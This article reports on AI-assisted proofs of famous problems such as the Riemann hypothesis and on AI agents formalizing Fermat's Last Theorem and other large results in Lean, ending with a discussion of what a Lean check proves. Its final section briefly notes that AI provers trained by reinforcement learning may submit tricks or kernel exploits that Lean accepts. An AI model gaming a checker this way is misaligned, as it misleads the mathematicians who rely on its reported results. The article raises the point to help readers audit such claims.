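On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up without any external force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this a stronger solution than OpenAI's. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a file of calculations that the pair had not yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) covered the paper.

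According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Tao ranked three AI-assisted claims by how well people had "digested" them. A human-readable proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force came first. The Navier–Stokes paper came second because it is readable but incomplete. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean, came last. Ranking the results by certainty a day later would almost reverse that order, because the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the Riemann proof, while the Navier–Stokes paper still lacked its certificate.

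### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero area, but the conjecture is that it must have the same dimension as the space around it, under a technical definition of dimension that can differ between sets of zero area. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number of dimensions.

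The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles made of yes-or-no choices. In the standard puzzle, each rule involves three of the choices, and the task is to satisfy all the rules at once. There are 2^*n* combinations of *n* choices, but the best known methods need only about 1.31^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, better methods could lower the 1.31 only to some limit above 1. A disproof would not make the puzzles easy, because the number of steps could still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI published its model's output for both results, so specialists can check them.

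OpenAI has not published the proof behind the third result, on the Yang–Mills problem. Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the forces between elementary particles, and its predictions agree with experiment, but nobody had given it a rigorous mathematical foundation. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists mathematically and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI says that its model has proved existence. Hindustan Times reports that the argument is 1,147 pages long and that a "shepherding committee" of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct. Checking the proof before publication is reasonable, but until it is published, the claim is much weaker evidence than the other two.

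Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported that in November the start-up Physical Superintelligence claimed to have proved a 2009 conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson wrote that he had mixed feelings about it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion and misses by only 38,262, as Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) explains. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than the square root of the number we count up to, which is a million when we count to a trillion.

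An unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a related question in August. Mathematicians could already prove that at least 41.6% of the zeros in question lie on the line the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this to 67.2% (Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*). The paper lists the model as its author, credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and says that Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it (Claude, 2026). Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and the November proof seems to take a different approach.

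Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, which includes a list of dates that he says Claude compiled. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dates up to 16 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | First entry, the "Stepanov determinant" |
| 20 October | Alpöge and Claude are trying several approaches, including one based on the distribution of primes |
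| 15 November | Combining several methods gives the breakthrough |
| 16 November | The proof extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis |
| 20 November | Alpöge publishes the Lean code |
| 21 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify it |
| 25 November | Anthropic staff publish two shorter versions |

The list covers 41 days, and Techno-Science accordingly reports about six weeks of work. But Quanta, in Torres's summary, describes months of repeated guidance by an expert, and Alpöge says he had been planning for the problem since he was a student. The list's first entry is ambiguous, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, identifies it as an announcement by OpenAI, which released its hundreds of results that day. If so, the six weeks began with an idea that a rival company's model had just supplied, and the full effort took longer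 and involved more people than the list suggests.

Alpöge had the result late on 15 November but waited several days to publish it. Because Anthropic was about to go public, he messaged its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce the result (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). He published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation for it was false.

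By his own account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked on a simpler problem, and steered Claude towards a setting where the same combination might work for the Riemann hypothesis. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

Reports differ on who came up with the central idea, a long chain of mathematical transformations. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that Alpöge credits the chain to Claude, while Hindustan Times says that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. The extracts from the note that thezvi reproduces fit the second version slightly better, since Alpöge writes that earlier ideas "led us" to consider a chain and gives Claude sole credit only for its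 length. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). These accounts all rest on the memory of Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude.

Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The amount of computing the work took is unclear, so outsiders can't tell whether a university could have afforded it.

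Alpöge also claims the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, as the zeta function does for all primes. Maier points out that the term "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often refers to a much broader family of functions, which this proof does not cover. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some of that family. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and people still have to check that the axioms match those theorems (Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*).

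### How the Riemann proof works

The proof derives from an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, where the task is to count the points on a curve in a finite number system. The method uses a polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at every point to be counted. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a 20-fold zero at every point, there can be at most 50 points. A higher number of repeats, or "multiplicity", gives a tighter limit.

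Mathematicians can use calculus to detect a repeated zero, because the derivative is also zero there. For example, (*x* − 3)² and its derivative, 2(*x* − 3), are both zero at 3. But whole numbers do not have derivatives, so mathematicians could not simply carry this argument over to the primes.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift replaces one more repetition. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand when *X* is a million.

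Root.cz describes one of the main ideas as building objects that are divisible by a very high power but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so showing that it is smaller than that shows that it is zero. The real objects are far more complicated, but a similar conflict between divisibility and size produces the limit on the primes.

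*The architecture of the announced proof*, an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three steps (*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026)):

1. The chain of lifts gives an upper limit on a quantity *G*(*x*) that measures how far the primes stray from their expected distribution. The limit is *G*(*x*) ≤ *x*^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as we like. It holds throughout certain ranges from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), such as from ten thousand to a million, and there are such ranges arbitrarily far along the number line.
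2. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the centre line would make *G*(*x*) break this limit somewhere in those ranges, so there are no zeros on the right.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs every relevant zero on the left with one on the right. There are none on the right, so there are none on the left either, and all of them lie on the line.

The second and third steps use well-understood mathematics, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has written an outside explanation of the proof in classical terms, with help from three AI systems. His 265-page draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements that it does not prove (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Readers can therefore follow how the parts fit together, but they have to rely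 on the Lean code for the hardest ones.

### A proof without a paper

Alpöge published no readable version of the proof. He released 175,187 files of Lean with almost no comments, and said a prose version had reached more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated the page count, but on 23 November he said it was a joke and apologized (Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*; Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026)). He also agreed with critics that the code was "full of garbage", although it compiled.

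The code soon shrank by more than 99%. Volunteers first tried deleting everything that the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8% of the lines. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then rewrote the proof with Claude and got it down to about 76,000 lines. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they unfolded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for steps to merge or remove, and packed the result up again. Some sections needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, while the people gave directions and suggestions. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the short version in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

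The argument is much less complicated than the 17 million lines suggested. The team also published a longer version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be easier to read. No mathematician had read the whole proof when the team released the two versions. Other projects have produced prose accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also largely with AI, and Root.cz reports that neither has had a full independent review by people.

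On the same day as Alpöge's note, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to release it a year later, and another Stanford mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument, according to Torres. Alpöge's proof was far less readable, but it gained acceptance faster because programs could check it. The Fields medallist James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct.

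The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award a prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said that the path to rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It said the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and it still referred to the Navier–Stokes results as "claims". According to International Business Times, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from before AI. The rules require at least two years to pass after publication, and no journal had published a full account of the Riemann proof by early December. The proof, which took six weeks to find, therefore cannot be officially accepted before December 2028.

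### One expert, thousands of agents, or one prompt

| Result | Human part | Time and computing | What others can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI) | OpenAI credits its agents with the solution | Reportedly 10,000 agents for 88 hours | A paper and a Lean proof that do not match |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Two mathematicians, with AI assistance | Unclear | A 79-page paper |
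| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | One expert chose the approach and guided the model | About six weeks, computing unclear | Lean code and partial explanations |
| Most of OpenAI's October release | A single prompt, according to OpenAI | About three hours per result | Manuscripts, some with Lean proofs |

The cases fit a pattern in which single prompts are enough for ordinary problems and famous ones need an expert or a huge budget. They can't establish that pattern, because the models and the problems differed as well as the methods. Nobody has given the same model the same famous problem with and without an expert.

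Claude's August work is the closest thing to such a test. Anthropic asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and it improved a partial result but found no proof. Three months later, working with Alpöge, a number theorist who had a particular plan, it succeeded. This suggests that Alpöge's choice of approach was important. But the internal model may have improved in the meantime, and by then OpenAI had published hundreds of new results that Alpöge and Claude could draw on.

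Alpöge's part may have been essential, but it was small for a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 167 years, and he did not have to master most of the techniques in the final argument. An expert who can propose a promising approach and leave the rest to a model could attempt many more problems in a career. How much this would speed up mathematics depends on how many people can propose such approaches and whether models learn to do it themselves.

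Formal checking also played a larger role in the Riemann case than in the olympiads. Without Lean, few people would have believed a proof that its own author could not explain. It is less clear that Lean helped to find the proof. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "also formalized the arguments", which could mean that they translated the argument into Lean after finding it. The timeline shows only four days between the generalized result and the release, so they either formalized much of the proof as they went along or produced millions of lines in less than a week.

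### What a few successes can prove

One correct proof is enough to refute the claim that AI can't contribute to the hardest problems in mathematics. According to thezvi, Tao said in mid-October that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035. Their surprise is decent evidence that AI's abilities had grown faster than even careful, close observers realised.

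As with OpenAI's August results, nobody outside the companies knows how many other famous problems they tried and failed to solve with their models. With earlier results, sceptics could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann proof is stronger evidence than, say, the Kakeya result because, as thezvi argues, people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test of advanced AI for years before anyone passed it, so nobody chose the target after seeing the result. Selection is still a concern, though, because people had also named other problems in advance, such as whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. No comparable proof has appeared for that problem, and the success rate across all the named problems remains unknown.

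The successes are even weaker evidence of what AI can do for ordinary mathematics. Famous problems attract the best models, large budgets and experts who have thought about them since they were students, while a typical mathematician works on a less famous problem with a subscription to an AI model. The successes are also weak evidence about other fields. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, a proof would provide almost no evidence about when AI will transform biology, even though it would be strong evidence that AI can transform mathematics.

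## How much work formalization takes

In 2024, putting a major theorem into Lean usually took a team of specialists several years. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude released millions of lines of Lean four days after they had the generalized Riemann result. If formalization is now that quick, one of the main obstacles to getting a claimed proof accepted is nearly gone. But other mathematicians can't necessarily build on code just because it compiles. Writing code they can build on has also become easier, but much more slowly.

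### Formalization by hand

After referees failed to certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to have a computer check it. His team finished in 2014, using proof assistants older than Lean, which appeared in 2013. Hales puts the work at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, which works out to roughly 100 lines per person per working day.

Georges Gonthier and his colleagues also needed more than six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to Knies, in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. They finished in 2012. The theorem says that any finite group (a system of symmetries) with an odd number of elements breaks down into especially simple pieces.

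Formalization was slow partly because prose proofs leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof could take days or even weeks to formalize, even when the proof assistant already had all the necessary concepts. Research often uses concepts that the proof assistant doesn't have. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough. The volunteers in this project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, took half a year to confirm the part he was most worried about and finished the rest in July 2022.

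Good planning helped a lot when Tao's volunteers formalized the proof of Marton's conjecture (the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture), which took about three weeks in late 2023. They worked from a "blueprint", a document that lists every definition and lemma and shows which ones depend on which. They could divide up the lemmas without having to trust each other because Lean checked every piece.

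Tao took this division of labour much further in the Equational Theories Project, which he started in September 2024. Its contributors set out to determine, for every pair of laws drawn from a list of 4,694, whether the first implies the second, which makes about 22 million questions. The laws are simple ones that an operation might obey, such as *x* · *y* = *y* · *x*. Many of the questions have short answers. For instance, let *x* · *y* be the winner when *x* plays *y* at rock-paper-scissors. The order of the players doesn't matter, but (rock · paper) · scissors is scissors, while rock · (paper · scissors) is rock. So the law *x* · *y* = *y* · *x* does not imply that brackets can be moved. Simple programs settled most of the questions in bulk, and people worked on the harder ones. The Lean proofs were complete by April 2025.

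Few areas of research divide up so neatly, and formalizing most of mathematics was still far from feasible. Buzzard (2020) quotes an estimate by the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk that formalizing undergraduate mathematics alone would take more than a hundred person-years. Topaz (2024) wrote that Mathlib was not yet at the level of research mathematics, although it could now define some of the objects that researchers in his field study. In a November 2024 discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), a Lean user called it hopeless to get people to formalize the classification of finite simple groups and suggested the task as a standard challenge for AI.

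### The first large machine translations

The start-up Math Inc. used its agent, Gauss, to formalize the strong prime number theorem in September 2025. The theorem gives an estimate of how quickly primes thin out and a limit on the estimate's error. Hales calls the result a "quasi-autoformalization", because people had to give Gauss more guidance whenever it got stuck.

In early 2026 Gauss completed the formalization of Viazovska's sphere-packing proof in eight dimensions. According to Live Science, a human team had already drawn up the blueprint and settled the overall structure, and expected the remaining work to take months. Gauss did it in days, not counting the time people had spent on the plan. About a week later, Math Inc. announced the 24-dimensional case, with about 500,000 lines of code that were later pruned to 200,000.

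Other groups tried to formalize whole textbooks. Josef Urban reported in January that AI had produced 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, covering large parts of a standard textbook. In May researchers at Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the result contained many errors. Lean doesn't check whether a definition matches the textbook's, so people have to find these mismatches, which takes longer when there is more code.

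### How agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a £1 million grant to spend five years reducing the theorem, in Lean, to results mathematicians knew by the 1980s. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents formalized a complete proof in eleven days.

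The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but then lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated each other's work. Anthropic switched to a platform built by DAPLab, a Columbia University group. The platform, also called Prove2Me, gave the agents a shared map of the project. Each entry on the map, or "card", holds one theorem statement and links to the statements its proof uses. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run day by day.

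**Dividing the theorem.** People wrote only the one-line statement of the main theorem. Suppose a theorem T follows from two lemmas, A and B. An agent posts A and B as new cards and writes a Lean proof of T that assumes them. Other agents then divide A and B in the same way, until the pieces are small enough to prove from Mathlib. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the largest pieces came from Wiles's argument. A counterexample would produce a peculiar curve. One part of the argument shows that this curve must correspond to a "modular form", a highly symmetrical function, and another shows that the modular form would have to be of a kind that doesn't exist.

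Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. A false lemma can't be proved, so every card that relies on it gets stuck. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma after arguing about one case without computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof.

Dozens of agents worked on the proofs in parallel, and the platform compiled each one they submitted. Every card also had an English description, so agents could search for lemmas that others had already proved, which sometimes saved a lot of time. The agents had estimated that one step would take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part.

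A card counts as proved once it has an accepted proof and all the cards below it are proved. At 10 p.m. on 17 August an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything above it as proved, up to Fermat's theorem. But the platform had checked each card separately, using placeholders for the lemmas below it. If the proof of A relies on B and the proof of B relies on A, both pass this check, even though neither is a real proof. So the team also downloaded and recompiled the whole tree and checked it for circular dependencies.

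In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard says he compiled the code himself and confirmed that it was correct. He considers the formalization very important news about what autoformalization can do, but essentially no news about Fermat's theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure of.

The agents built on human work that the eleven days do not include. They used Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other project. The main argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formalization by people covers the smaller ones. Still, this earlier work doesn't explain most of the speed, since Buzzard's team had the same material and expected to need years.

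### The second run

In November Anthropic had 1,000 agents, running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, do the job again. They finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time the first run took, and their proof was a seventh as long. This time the agents had a shared database and ordinary programming tools instead of Prove2Me, and almost no human guidance. The most detailed account, in Russian, is *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026).

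One agent led the other 999. Within ten minutes it had set up database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes and recording finished work. It first split the agents into groups of 16 or 17, one for each of the 60 statements they had to prove. After 27 minutes they had proved three. The leader then set aside 47 that the groups had judged too difficult and moved nearly all the agents to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes to prove.

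The hardest of the remaining statements was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument starts from. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at under 1%. When almost everything else was done, the leader assigned nearly all the agents, about 750, to the theorem, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They proved it after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the whole proof 18 minutes later. The run could not have finished much sooner unless they had proved this theorem faster.

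The second run was easier than the first because Anthropic gave the agents the list of intermediate results, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas from earlier work. Choosing definitions and lemmas is a large part of a formalization, so "nine times faster" overstates how much the agents had improved in three months. The second run also still used a third as many output tokens as the first, so some of the speedup came from running more agents at once.

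### Groups, algebraic geometry and Goldbach

The challenge from the 2024 discussion lasted two years. In early November 2026, Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Scientific American, the original proof is 10,000 to 15,000 pages long, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. The Feit–Thompson theorem, which took Gonthier's team six years to formalize, was only the first major step in that proof.

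Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers during the formalization, all minor and correctable. That is about two per paper, which supports the common view among mathematicians that published proofs often contain small mistakes but the theorems are usually true. It is weaker evidence about other fields, because group theorists have checked this proof unusually carefully.

Axiom also announced formalizations of the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems, and of the Stacks Project. The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Lean had very little algebraic geometry before. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the work's 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code. The company organized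 the agents in a loose hierarchy but otherwise let them find their own tasks. Quanta reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's formalizations, but not with Meta's formalized textbooks.

Nobody seriously doubted the Weil conjectures or Fermat's theorem, so the checks changed little. There was more doubt about the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. Harald Helfgott claimed a proof in 2013, but it had some problems, and by the time he believed he had fixed them, the argument ran to more than 500 pages. There was a Lean proof by 10 November 2026. Mathematicians had gone 13 years without being quite sure, and fast formalization could shorten this kind of wait the most.

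### Length and cost

Mathematicians use the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built an early proof-checking system in the late 1960s. Wiedijk compared compressed files of the two versions, to reduce the effect of long names and repetition, and got values of about 4 for textbook material.

The large projects don't come with a comparable measurement, but lines of code per page give a rough idea.

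| Result | Informal proof | Formal proof | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 250 pages | 500,000 lines | About 2,000 |
| Stacks Project | 7,654 pages | About 16 million lines | About 2,100 |
| Unit distance conjecture | 18 pages | 1.2 million lines | About 67,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | 129 pages | About 13 million lines | About 100,000 |

A printed page has perhaps 40 lines, so the first two rows correspond to about 50 formal lines per printed line. The other two rows are so high because their page counts leave out most of the mathematics. Wiles's 129 pages depend on a large literature that the agents also had to formalize, and Buzzard puts the total at thousands of pages. If the total was 5,000 pages, the formalization took 2,600 lines per page, close to the figure for the Stacks Project. A ratio calculated from a single paper therefore mostly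 shows how much of the background Mathlib lacks.

Length also depends on how the code is written, as the shortened Riemann proof shows. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines in the first Fermat proof are boilerplate that a program generated. Lines per day is therefore a poor measure of progress. Claude's agents wrote more than a million lines a day, compared with 100 for each person on Flyspeck, but they didn't do ten thousand times as much mathematics.

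Anthropic has not said what the first run cost. It used about six billion output tokens, which would cost $300,000 at a hypothetical price of $50 per million. The agents must also have read a great deal of text, which would add to the bill. The total could still be less than Buzzard's £1 million or more, and Buzzard himself wonders about this. Smaller theorems are much cheaper. Anthropic researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, the ternary Goldbach statement for all sufficiently large odd numbers, using three personal Claude subscriptions.

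Mathematicians outside the companies now formalize their own papers too. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor describes himself as probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in 2025, but about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly. He and a colleague started in February 2026 and had two papers in Lean within a month. More than a dozen people in his field have since done the same. He says the code was extremely poor in February and has improved dramatically. Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six parts that must fit together at the end, and once he has verified one part in Lean, he can take more risks with the others.

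### What is still scarce

**Good definitions.** Suppose one file defines a curve by its equation and another defines it as an abstract shape with certain properties. A theorem about one kind of curve can't be applied to the other until somebody proves that the definitions agree. Mathlib's contributors try to choose one definition for each concept, general enough for every later use, and this can take several attempts. An agent with one theorem to prove has no reason to look for such general definitions. Claude's agents proved the famous theorems behind Fermat's only in the special cases the argument needed, so anyone who needs a full version has to start again or generalize the agents' code.

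**Library structure and reviewers.** Wiedijk observed that formal libraries were either open to many contributors or well organized, but not both. Mathlib comes closest to being both, because experienced users review every addition. They check whether a lemma duplicates an existing one, has a name people can find, and is as general as it should be. Lean can't check any of these things. Mathlib has grown to 2.5 million lines in about nine years. At that pace, reviewing the 29 million lines of the first Fermat proof and the Stacks Project would take about a century. Shorter proofs would reduce this time a lot, and AI could do some of the reviewing, but Lean's kernel can't check the quality of a review.

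**Upkeep.** Lean gets a new version roughly every month, and Mathlib changes every day as people rename and generalize its contents. Code that compiled a year ago often fails with the current library. A project that stays on an old version is still good evidence that its theorem is true, but it is hard to combine with newer work. Upkeep is probably the easiest of these problems to automate, since error messages show where the code has broken and a repair either compiles or doesn't.

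**Computing power.** Buzzard found that the Fermat code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine, and that Lean was sometimes sluggish even with 500 gigabytes of memory. Changing a basic definition in a project of that size may require recompiling most of it. Few university departments could do this routinely, so large and untidy proofs are harder for outsiders to improve.

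### Whether to formalize everything now

In September 2026 the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to put all known mathematics into formal code. He asks people to imagine the next trillion lines, which would be 400,000 times the size of Mathlib.

The main objection to doing this quickly comes from people who have spent years formalizing mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say they want nearly all of it formalized eventually. But they argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubts is valuable only if people use it, for instance to generalize the theorem or connect it with another area. Their best example is sphere packing. After Gauss finished the eight-dimensional proof, the original team tried to tidy up the code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and started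 again, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either.

Avigad and colleagues go further, claiming that a bad formalization is worse than none and that a failed attempt to formalize all of mathematics could set the field back by decades. They worry that such a failure would discourage good research and disrupt the habits that research depends on. For example, once a company has announced that a subject is "formalized", a doctoral student may get too little credit for formalizing it properly to win a grant or a job. This is plausible, but Avigad and colleagues give no example of it happening, and the sphere-packing team and Buzzard both carried on with their own formalizations.

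One argument for speed is that correctness matters more than they allow. Buzzard, who signed that essay, wrote in September that he looked forward to machines finding incomplete arguments in the Langlands program, a large area of number theory, and to seeing which papers rely on results that are only "known to the experts". Helfgott's proof shows that such doubts can last for years. Formalization can also reduce referees' work, which matters more when a company can release hundreds of manuscripts in a day. A rough formal proof that nobody reuses would be enough for both purposes.

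Supporters can also reply that rough code is a first draft. The Riemann proof shrank by more than 99% within days, and the second Fermat proof was far shorter than the first. If AI keeps getting better at rewriting, it may take less work to formalize now and tidy up later. The sphere-packing team's experience counts against this, but it dates from early 2026, when the tools were much worse. But a shorter proof is not necessarily more reusable, and the people who shortened the Riemann proof did it partly by unfolding its definitions, which a library needs to get right.

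A good library would probably help AI too. Avigad and colleagues want agents to write formal proofs as they work and discard wrong ideas early, which is hard if the agents must first build the subject from scratch. The Fermat agents were much faster when they started with definitions and lemmas, although the model and the number of agents had also changed. I expect mathematicians to need both quick formalization to check results in doubt and slower, more careful formalization of the definitions everyone shares. The main danger is that people will be allowed to count the quick checks as a substitute for the careful work.

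### Whether formalization is still the bottleneck

Formalization is no longer the obstacle to checking a finished proof that it was in 2024. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem went from a five-year project to an eleven-day one, and a mathematician with little programming experience can now put a paper into Lean with a subscription to a good model. It still takes work, especially where Mathlib lacks the background, but the amount is falling quickly, and it mostly requires computing rather than years of specialists' time.

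Building a library that people and machines can share is still slow because it depends on choices that Lean can't check. People also have to confirm that a formal statement means what it should. In his own project, for example, Buzzard is still adding the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib. He is also preparing a document in which people can explore a more modern proof of Fermat's theorem than the one Claude formalized. He promised his funders both, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce the document for him.

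## What a successful Lean check does and does not establish

Readers can't judge how much to believe from a company's statement alone that its theorem "is checked in Lean". In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a Xena blog post of 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about such a claim. Does the statement written in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary mathematics? Can Lean process all the code without an error? Is the theorem that the code proves really that statement? And does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? He had AI-written code particularly in mind. People who formalize theorems by hand seldom want to get an invalid proof accepted, but reinforcement learning rewards a prover for anything Lean accepts, including a trick.

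### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Mathematicians call this statement fidelity, and Lean's conventions make it easy to get wrong. In Lean, 1/0 = 0, because division has to return a number for every input and 0 is a convenient choice. This doesn't lead to contradictions, since rules such as (*a*/*b*) × *b* = *a* come with the condition that *b* isn't 0. But it can change what a statement means. Take the claim that the equation 1/*x* = −*x* has a real solution. On paper the claim is false, because multiplying by *x* gives 1 = −*x*², and no real number has a negative square. Lean accepts this proof of it:

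```lean
import Mathlib

theorem has_solution : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = -x :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The proof uses 0 as the solution, and `simp` simplifies both sides to 0. The theorem is valid in Lean, but it differs from the claim on paper. Writing `x ≠ 0 ∧` ("*x* is not zero, and") after the comma restores the intended meaning, and the corrected statement has no proof.

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that is too strong. It states Fermat's Last Theorem as *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* ≥ 3. This compiles, but nobody can prove it, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Such mistakes tend to come to light when every attempt at a proof fails. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because they make the proof easier.

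No program can check whether a formal statement matches what people mean, so someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the statement and every definition behind it. This is often quick because experts have already reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, but it takes much longer when Mathlib lacks the concepts. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

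He thinks the proof in Axiom's code is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This argument is better than it sounds, because if the code defined one of the groups on the list wrongly, the real group would usually be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the argument doesn't cover a definition so loose that it includes groups that don't belong on the list, since that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

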